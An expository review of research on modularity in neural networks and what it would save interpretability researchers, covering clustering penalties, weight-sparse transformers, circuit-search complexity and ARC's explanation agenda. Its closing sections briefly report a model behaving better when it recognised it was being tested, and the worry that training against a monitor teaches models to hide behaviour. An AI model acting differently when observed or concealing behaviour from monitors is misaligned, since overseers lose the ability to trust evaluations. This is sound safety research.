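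The modularity score somewhat overstates the result. Penalizing connections also raised *Q* when the task was to report whether any four pixels were on, which can't be divided into left and right. So some of the increase comes from having fewer connections, whatever the task. The separate inputs and faster adaptation are better evidence that the networks had divided the original task.

Penalizing the number of connections worked about as well as penalizing their length. The penalty also produced about as much modularity as changing goals at the most effective rate, and combining the two produced more.

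Separation did not reduce accuracy here. Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with fewer connections had fewer numbers to tune, and that a mutation in one part of a modular network did less damage to the other parts. These advantages may not carry over to gradient descent, which calculates a slope for every weight instead of trying random mutations. Clune and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a penalty on connection length made learning networks more modular, and a follow-up in which other learning algorithms did not reproduce this result.

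### Wiring and clustering penalties

Later researchers added similar penalties to the loss used in gradient descent. Brain-inspired modular training, a method from 2023, gives every neuron a position in space and penalises each weight according to the distance it spans. A network can then lower its loss by keeping strongly connected neurons close together.

Golechha and colleagues penalised connections between clusters directly. They divided each layer into equal clusters before training, without regard to what the neurons might do, and used

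total loss = prediction loss − *λ* · *C*

where *C* is the share of the squared weights that lies inside clusters and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With this loss, a one-layer transformer solved modular addition with essentially no connections between clusters. It seemed to use the same trigonometric method as an ordinary network. In classifiers of small photographs, circuits from ordinary networks had 61 per cent more parameters on average than circuits from clustered ones. Filan and colleagues had also made networks more clustered, using a penalty or specially arranged starting weights, with little loss of accuracy.

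An early version of the paper by Golechha and colleagues also reported that the clusters had separate functions, such as one that was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. The later version, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, did not support this finding.

Clustering may also reduce how much a layer can store. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and separate clusters can't share directions. If a layer had room for 2^40 directions, about a trillion, splitting it into four equal clusters would leave room for 2^10 in each, or 4,096 in total. Golechha and colleagues present this as a benefit because an interpreter has fewer possible features to search through, but it is a severe loss of capacity for a network that relies on superposition.

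### Competition between modules

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) restricted which neurons the network could use at once and left the weights unconstrained. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each photograph, the network kept only the module with the strongest activity and set the others to zero.

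If nothing prevents it, one module tends to dominate this competition. A module that responds slightly more strongly gets more photographs, and therefore more gradient, which makes it respond more strongly still. To prevent this, Rossigneux and Haroun added two terms to the loss, neither of which uses the photographs' labels. One rewards a clear choice of module for each photograph, and the other rewards equal use of all the modules across a batch.

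They tested the method on photographs from 100 categories. The table shows how much information a photograph's category gives about which module is most active, as a percentage of the maximum possible with four modules.

| Training | Accuracy | Information about the module |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 3% |
| Clustering penalty | 57.7% | 4% |
| Competition | 57.8% | 47% |

Related categories, such as breeds of dog, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance, so the modules had specialised. This reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, or about two points with 16 modules. Applying the method to an earlier layer also reduced accuracy, apparently because the features there were still useful for many kinds of picture.

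Disabling modules gave a less clear result. In the layer from the table, disabling a module reduced accuracy by 22 points on the categories that mainly used it and by 11 points on the others. The difference between these drops, also 11 points, was no larger than in an ordinary network divided in the same way. In the next layer, the difference was 18 points, compared with 7 for an ordinary network.

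The most useful comparison for separability is a version trained with all the modules on. These modules also specialised, but they worked poorly when the network could use only one at a time. Rossigneux and Haroun conclude that the modules had adapted to each other. Modules could work alone only when training made them do so. The experiments covered image classifiers with one to three divided layers, so they don't show whether a whole network could work this way.

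### Why separate solutions are rare

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, studied a task that divides perfectly. A network receives four numbers and must apply a different random curve to each. Every output has its own error, so learning any one curve lowers the loss, however well the network has learned the others. The argument from search cost should work best here. But an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons mixed the inputs in its early layers and unmixed them in its later ones, instead of keeping the four calculations apart.

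Qian and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible solutions. An even simpler network, with four hidden neurons and no activation function, only has to output its four inputs unchanged. The first layer's 16 weights can form almost any matrix, as long as the second layer's weights form its inverse. In a separated solution, each hidden neuron carries one input, so 12 of the 16 weights must be exactly zero. A random choice among the working solutions would therefore practically never be a separated one.

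Ordinary weight decay doesn't push a network to keep *a* and *b* in separate neurons, because the sum of squared weights is the same if two neurons carry (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 instead.

### Noise that grows with activity

Real neurons are noisy, and their noise usually grows with their activity. Qian and colleagues added noise of this kind to each hidden neuron during training, with variance

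*σ*² · |*h*|^*α*

where *h* is the neuron's activation and *σ* sets the overall strength. With *α* = 0, the noise is the same at every level of activity. With *α* = 1, it resembles the noise of real neurons (Poisson noise), and with *α* = 2, its typical size is proportional to the activation. The noise passes through the outgoing weights *w*, so on average it adds

*σ*² · Σ *w*² · |*h*|^*α*

to the squared error of a network with one hidden layer. The sum covers every weight from a hidden neuron to an output.

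The network that carries *a* and *b* shows why the type of noise matters. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the added error, in units of *σ*², is as follows.

| Noise | Separate neurons for *a* and *b* | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (*α* = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson-like (*α* = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Proportional (*α* = 2) | 1 | 1 |

With constant noise, the added error is just a weight decay penalty. Poisson-like noise penalises mixing because two half-active neurons are noisier in total than one active neuron and one silent one. The advantage of not mixing depends on one of the inputs being zero. Proportional noise makes no difference in this example, and in the experiments it didn't produce separate parts in networks without an activation function either.

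In the network that learned four curves, which had an activation function, both Poisson-like and proportional noise produced four separate channels, but constant noise did not. Replacing the noise with a loss penalty based on a similar sum over all the layers also produced separate channels. The effect was weaker with activation functions that level off, such as tanh. Saha and colleagues found a similar contrast between softplus and tanh in their recurrent networks.

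This work may also explain the surprising effect of dropout that Filan and colleagues measured. Dropout adds noise whose variance grows with the square of the neuron's activation, and it also produced separate channels in the task with four curves.

The penalty doesn't prevent a network from combining values when the task requires it. In one variation, the network had to combine two of the four inputs before applying the curves. It did so in its first layer and kept four separate channels after that. When it had to combine two of the results instead, it did so only in its last layer.

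### The price in data

Stronger noise separated the channels more but increased the network's errors, even in tests without noise. The penalty avoids the disruption that noise causes during training but still requires a lot of data.

To discover that an output depends on only one of *D* inputs, the network has to find out that the output doesn't change with the other inputs. It can estimate this from examples that lie close together, and it needs at least *D* of them to estimate *D* slopes. Suppose "close" means within a small cube whose side is 1/*m* of each input's range. That cube contains only 1/*m*^*D* of all the examples, so the total number needed is about

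*N* ≈ *β* · *D* · *m*^*D*

where *β* is an allowance for curves that aren't quite straight within the cube. With *m* = 5 and *β* = 1, two inputs need 50 examples, four need 2,500 and eight need about 3 million. In experiments, the number of examples at which separate channels appeared did grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Like Qian and colleagues, the argument from program search compares an exponential requirement with a much smaller one. In both accounts, a learner that already knew the task's divisions could learn all the curves at once from about as many examples as one curve requires. The search argument treats this reduction as a reason to expect networks with separate parts. But according to Qian and colleagues, a learner that can represent any function needs exponentially many examples to find the divisions in the first place. Simon's watchmaker parable also leaves out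 how the divisions are found.

The two accounts are compatible if they concern different properties. The argument from search cost is about how training reaches a low loss, which is easier when the network gets partial credit for each curve. The argument about rare solutions is about which of the many low-loss solutions training finds. A network can learn four curves one after another and still mix them in every layer. The exponential estimate assumes that the learner treats every smooth function as equally possible and that the examples are evenly spread, so it is little help in estimating how much data a language model would need to separate its parts.

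Separation helped networks generalize once it existed. In another experiment, Qian and colleagues gave a network separate channels for two inputs and trained it on opposite quarters of a disc. It usually learned the correct function for the other two quarters as well, while a fully connected network did not. But two or three of the 20 networks with separate channels learned a different function that fitted the training data equally well but was wrong elsewhere.

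### Transformers with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a more direct approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on computer code, and after every update they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of nonzero weights started at 100 per cent and usually fell to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A zeroed weight still received a gradient, so it could return if it became large enough. The models also kept only about a quarter of their activations at each step.

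A neuron with few connections has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated computations. To test whether having fewer connections made circuits smaller, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few components as possible and fixed the others at their average activity. The sparse model's circuits matched the task performance of those in an ordinary model with roughly a sixteenth as many connections, though the two models predicted code about equally well. Disabling only the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

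### The quotation-mark circuit

One of these circuits decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer read the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that there is a mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records which kind it is.
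2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there. A positive value makes the model output a double mark, and a negative value makes it output a single one.

The complete circuit has 12 components and nine connections. Few published circuits from language models are this simple. Unlike the account of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, its description doesn't leave a large unexplained part of the network in place. But the two neurons and the attention head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so changing them could affect other behaviour.

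A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and another compares that average with a threshold for nested lists. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues so predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it close a simple list with two brackets by putting an extra open bracket in an earlier comment. These predictions held for the whole model, which is better evidence for the explanation than a high faithfulness score on familiar prompts.

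The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, although the essential computation uses only four. Gao and colleagues think they could have traced the quotation-mark circuit without examples of the task, but probably not the bracket circuit. They also chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those circuits looked simple.

### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

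Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones that can skip individual zeros. The training method adds to the inefficiency by leaving many neurons permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues think both problems can be reduced, but doubt that sparse models of this kind will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones.

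Sparsity also directly reduces a model's ability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the model by adding neurons, while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, made circuits smaller and predictions better. The researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

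To study ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second test worked less well. Yan and colleagues published a decomposition method in 2026 that offers another way to look for sparse circuits in a finished model.

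### Why ordinary training doesn't pay for separation

Training that separates a network's parts can improve or reduce its performance. Evolved networks with a penalty on connections performed better than those without one, while competition lowered a classifier's accuracy by about one point. Ordinary training doesn't favor separation even when separated and mixed solutions have the same loss, because there are far more mixed ones. When separation reduces accuracy, gradient descent moves away from it. If a designer has a fixed compute budget, a method that needs 100 times as much compute per unit of ability will produce a much weaker model.

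The benefits of separate parts also tend to appear outside training. Modular retina networks adapted faster after the goal changed, and the network with separate channels did better in parts of the disc it had never seen. A loss calculated on a fixed set of examples doesn't reward either advantage. Researchers have to make the benefit matter during training, by changing the goal or adding noise, or else penalize the network for dependence between its parts.

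However, separability itself may not require these trade-offs. Clustering, competition and zero weights all require the parts to line up with particular neurons. In Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, functions were separable only along directions that did not line up with particular neurons. A dense network may therefore develop some separability without special training, in a form that is harder to find. The need for special training is evidence against inferring separable parts from the difficulty of searching for large programs, but it doesn't prove that ordinary networks have no separable parts.

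## What modularity would save an interpreter

The last step of the argument from search cost is that a person can understand a network one piece at a time. How much work that takes depends on more than whether the pieces exist. A rough formula separates the costs:

cost ≈ *F* + *N* · *c* + *M* · *i*

*F* is the effort needed to find the parts, *N* is the number of parts, and *c* is the effort needed to understand one. *M* is the number of interactions between parts that someone has to check, and *i* is the effort needed to check one. Each of the four properties mainly affects a different term.

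| Property | Term it lowers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small | *c* | Each part has fewer neurons and connections to read |
| Reused | *N* | One explanation covers every task that uses the part |
| Separable | *M* | The interpreter can ignore most pairs of parts |
| Learned in steps | possibly *F* | Someone who follows training can look for one part at a time |

Modularity can save an interpreter a lot of work. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, but if each part interacts with only ten others, the interpreter has to check 5,000 pairs.

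But lowering one term can raise another. If an interpreter splits a thousand parts of 100 neurons into 10,000 parts of ten neurons, each part is easier to read, but the number of pairs of parts rises from half a million to 50 million. Reuse removes copies, but anyone who changes a shared digit reader has to check every part that depends on it.

### The long tail of rare skills

Suppose a network came with its parts already separated and labelled, so that *F* and *M* were zero. The interpreter would only have to read the parts, starting with the most used. The quantization model gives an idea of how many that would be, if we assume that each skill has one part. If examples need skill *k* in proportion to *k*^(−(1 + *α*)), the share of use still unexplained after the *K* commonest skills is about

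*K*^(−*α*) / (*α* · *ζ*(1 + *α*))

where *ζ*(*s*) is the sum of *k*^(−*s*) over all whole numbers *k* from 1 upwards. Making the unexplained share ten times smaller multiplies the number of parts by 10^(1/*α*).

| *α* | Parts to read, 10% unexplained | Parts to read, 1% unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5,900 |
| 0.1 | 6 billion | 60 billion billion |

The last row is the closest to language models, since Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the Pythia family. But that row overstates an interpreter's work on any particular network, because it includes skills the network hasn't learned. Suppose *α* is 0.1 and a network has learned the billion most common skills, which cover 88 per cent of all use. An interpreter could then explain 90 per cent of what this network does by reading about 4 million parts, and 99 per cent by reading about 490 million.

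Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that a day's work is often enough to fully understand one of these models' circuits. At that rate, one person would need about 16,000 working years to understand 4 million parts. A perfectly modular network could therefore still be far too large for people to read.

The rare skills at the end of the list may matter most for safety, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave badly only in unusual situations. With *α* = 0.5, a skill that one example in a million needs is about the 5,300th most common. An interpreter working down the list would reach it only after explaining about 99 per cent of use. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott similarly argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a simplified account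 of a model keeps the general patterns but loses the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

An interpreter who knows what a dangerous skill would look like can search for it directly instead of starting with the most common skills. *N* is then small, and *F* accounts for most of the effort.

### Finding a circuit in the worst case

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied theoretically how hard that search can be. They treated a circuit as a subset of the neurons in a feedforward network. For each of several kinds of search, they asked whether an algorithm could always finish in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

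The interpreter's basic problem is to find a circuit, within a size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. Testing a candidate takes a single run, but a network of 100 neurons contains about 17 trillion groups of ten. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. A fast method for it would therefore also solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

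| What the interpreter wants | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| A small circuit that gives the right output on one input | NP-complete |
| A small circuit that gives the right output on every possible input | Harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete for one input |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast |
| A circuit that works on one input, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Fast |

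The first problem stays hard even if the network is shallow and the circuit is small. Trying every group of *u* neurons among *n* takes roughly *n*^*u* tests, much as finding *k* secret bits by trial takes about *n*^*k*. The proof implies that, under standard assumptions, the exponent must grow with *u* for any algorithm. Small circuits are therefore easier to read, but finding them may still take a lot of computation. The problem remains hard even if we accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one.

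The last problem in the table is much easier. One method is to remove neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a working circuit, and the neuron whose removal changed the output is essential to it. This takes at most one test per neuron, but the circuit may contain many other neurons it doesn't need.

Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automatic methods, which delete components one at a time when doing so has little effect, are well suited to finding circuits of this kind. That would explain why researchers could remove a fifth of the edges from GPT-2's indirect-object circuit without making it less faithful. The gap between one input and all inputs may also help explain why circuits that work on one set of prompts can fail on another.

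Worst-case results describe the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be easier to interpret. If removing a neuron always had the same effect, regardless of which others had been removed, one test per neuron would be enough to rank them all. Separable parts would then lower *F* as well as *M*. But if two circuits back each other up, removing one neuron at a time may have no visible effect, so the interpreter has to test combinations. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks could have structure that makes the search easy, but they think the evidence so far suggests they don't. They also note that NP-complete problems can be translated into a standard logic problem for which engineers have built good solvers, so the local searches may be practical in some cases.

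### A search that follows training

Training is also a search through an enormous space, and it succeeds. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has argued that a search for explanations might succeed by following the same path. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose researchers can define an explanation formally and write a program that scores one. Finding explanations is then a search with a clear objective, as training is.
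2. Suppose an explanation needs no more parameters than the network. A blind search for the explanation would take no longer than a blind search for the network.
3. Training isn't blind, because it improves the weights a little at a time. So suppose also that each small change to the network requires a change to the explanation that is no larger. Someone with a good explanation of the current weights can then update it about as easily as training updates the weights.
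4. An explanation can therefore grow alongside the network, at a cost comparable to that of training.

Learning in steps matters for the third stage. Suppose explaining the 20-choice program takes as much searching as finding it. An interpreter who explains each half when it appears during training needs about 2,000 trials, while one who starts after training and can't check an explanation of either half alone may need a million.

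The second stage does not always hold, as Christiano shows with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, which makes the explanation larger than the program. Christiano answers that such a pattern affects the grid noticeably only if the grid is large enough for the pattern to appear often by chance. A search that uses as much computation as the simulation should then also find it.

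The revised claim is that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the network. Christiano calls this the key conjecture. It is unproven, but it seems plausible and ARC had found no clear counterexample. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano puts the chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it at "less than 50-50". The main reason for optimism is that mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they found.

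This conjecture is consistent with the results of Adolfi and colleagues, whose interpreter receives finished weights that could come from anywhere, including from someone who designed them to be hard to analyse. Christiano's interpreter studies a network that training was able to find, and it can observe the training.

A person couldn't read the explanation. For GPT-3, it might have up to 175 billion parameters, and another program would use it to check for particular behaviours. This avoids the human labour in *N* · *c* by giving up on human understanding.

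David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the search could be kept reasonably small. One objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025) concerns a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation deriving both facts from gravity would be better than one listing them separately. But a search that rewarded such connections could use far more computation than training did, because it would be explaining things the model never learned. In a 2026 reply, ARC proposed a single explanation, about as large as the model, that describes only the structure added by training. The program using it would spend extra computation on other details when someone asks about them.

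### Explaining a network by its history

Finished weights may also hide structure that was visible during training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient reader could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network, nobody could recover its parts from the weights, even if the original was modular. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives this as a reason to monitor training and record each structure as it forms. A program would then use the record and the weights to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, without waiting for an example to appear in tests.

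A related suggestion is to explain a circuit as a series of small modifications, each of which made the previous version more useful. If training works this way, an interpreter can explain a large circuit one modification at a time. This is the most direct way the argument from search cost could help interpretability, because it relies on learning happening in steps and doesn't require the finished parts to be separable.

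However, a history can be short without being helpful. The game-playing network AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed would reproduce its weights exactly, but anyone using it would have to repeat the training. A useful history has to be longer and much quicker to apply. ARC admits that it does not fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind.

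The history also has to include what training later changed. The mutation that completed EQU usually destroyed a simpler function, and many quiet features faded after the loss had fallen. A record of only when each part first appeared could therefore include parts that the finished network no longer has.

### What the parts do together

Understanding every part of a network may still leave its behaviour unexplained. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives an example with a small logic circuit. The circuit has two halves that read the same eight inputs, each made of seven AND and OR gates, and a final OR gate combines their results. The gates in each half look randomly arranged, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every input. This is because one half computes the opposite of the other, so one of them is always true, and studying either half alone could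 not reveal that relationship.

ARC measures such explanations in bits, adding the information in the structure noticed to the surprise that remains in the circuit's behaviour. With no explanation, the circuit could give either answer on each of the 256 possible inputs, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR brings the total down to about 107 bits, because an OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. Noticing how the gates in the two halves match brings it down to 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

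The interaction term is largest for someone who wants a proof. To prove that a curve detector in an image network works as described, for example, a researcher would have to show that no other neuron cancels its signal. ARC considers such proofs unworkable for large networks and prefers to assume that parts don't interact unless someone has found evidence that they do. This makes *M* much smaller, but the conclusion may change when someone finds another interaction.

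ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how hard the interactions can be to understand even in a tiny network. It is a collection of models trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a model with 32 parameters, but it has not managed to understand one with 432. The larger model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and gives the right position 95.3 per cent of the time.

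Five of those 16 neurons have few strong connections, and ARC could work out what they compute. One tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent one. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and the errors in ARC's approximate descriptions become more serious as the analysis reaches them. ARC also designed a 22-neuron network by hand that solves the task with 99 per cent accuracy, so the task wasn't the obstacle.

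ARC's standard is stricter than that of most circuit studies. An explanation has to predict the model's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as testing the model on random examples would. But the model has only sixteen neurons, so the result is still a warning against judging how hard a network is to understand by its number of parts alone.

### The price of labour

Some researchers hope that modularity would make the cost of understanding a network grow only in proportion to its size. Even then, understanding it could be too expensive. If understanding a network costs 100 times as much as training it, a developer who spends $100 million on training would need another $10 billion to understand it.

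One rough estimate for image classifiers was much worse than that. Training a classifier on ImageNet cost about $50, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years studying one such network. At $250,000 a year, the study cost $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much as the training. The $50 leaves out the researchers' time and the data needed for training, and the first careful study of any network is bound to cost more than later ones.

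The ratio of the cost of understanding a network to the cost of training it may also fall as networks grow. According to one early set of measurements, the cost of training a language model grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.6, so a model ten times as large costs about 40 times as much to train. If the cost of understanding grows only tenfold, a ratio of 100 falls to 25. But a ratio of 50,000 would fall to 1 only if the network became almost 70 million times as large.

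Computer makers understand their laptops well enough to fix them, although no single employee understands every component. They built up that knowledge over many years as they designed each component. Developers don't build up the same knowledge of a trained network, because they don't design its internal parts. They could train one small module at a time and study each before adding the next, but they would lose much of the advantage of training the whole network at once.

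AI systems could reduce the price of each explanation. If an AI could explain one part for a dollar, explaining the 4 million parts in the earlier example would cost $4 million, which a large developer could easily afford. Those parts also form 8 trillion pairs, and checking every pair would cost $80 million even at a thousandth of a cent each. Cheap AI labour therefore helps most with reading individual parts, and separability remains valuable because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parts.

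The published plans are more ambitious than the results so far. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training specialised assistants that are better than people at interpreting networks. *Returning to ARC* describes researchers who use AI extensively in their technical work, and a plan to automate much more of it. Researchers also use AI for narrower jobs, such as judging whether the parts a decomposition finds are readable. None of this work includes an AI system that has explained a whole large language model.

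Automation also requires a reliable way to check the explanations. One test Gao favours replaces a model's activations with those the explanations predict, and measures how much worse the model performs. An AI system could run this test on millions of parts without human help. But Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, so researchers use weaker tests to measure progress.

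### Whether to aim for full understanding

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the whole project is probably misguided. They compare neural networks to the weather and the brain, which scientists study mostly through large-scale patterns rather than by tracing every molecule or neuron. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, into a paragraph. If someone could, a far smaller model would presumably have been enough.

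This is a good argument against short explanations, but modularity doesn't require a short one. A network made of millions of small circuits could have a very long explanation, of which a reader needs only the parts relevant to one question. But it is hard to know which parts are relevant. In the discussion of Gao's essay, one reader objected that nobody can be sure of an answer about one part of a model without ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would change that answer. The same reader pointed out that self-repair, and attention heads that work against the right answer, make this a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

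Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, researchers took months to find a group of components for one task, and the components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's activations into readable features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study and control patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach they call top-down.

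*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that interpretability has already improved AI systems. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for analysing image networks to build one of the best classifiers of the time. Gao points to progress towards full understanding. Circuits in weight-sparse transformers handle tasks about as difficult as the indirect-object task with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while the circuit for the indirect-object task used 26 whole heads. These circuits come from different models, but Gao guesses that the methods will extend to existing models. Gao also accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

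Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in 2025 that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. The team argues that interpretability can have a large effect without near-complete understanding of a network.

Understanding only part of a model can be useful. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. Researchers found that the model often recognised that it was being tested. They identified a direction in its activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need a list of the model's other parts. In the formula, *N* was close to 1, and *F* was manageable because they already knew what they were looking for.

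Rob Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with Nanda suggests a more general target of detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time and using other safety methods to fill the gaps. If the missing concepts were a random tenth, a monitor would have an 81 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous one on any single occasion. But a method that learns concepts from examples will tend to miss the rarest ones, so the chance could be much lower for a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

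*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach measures the wrong thing. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but researchers judge the results against methods that skip that work. Research survives if it beats those methods on a chosen measure, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Another concern, raised in the discussion of Gao's essay, is that training a model to avoid a warning signal may teach it to hide the behaviour that triggers the signal instead of giving it up. Supporters of full understanding hope that it would be harder to fool this way, because a developer could find the cause of the behaviour and correct it directly.
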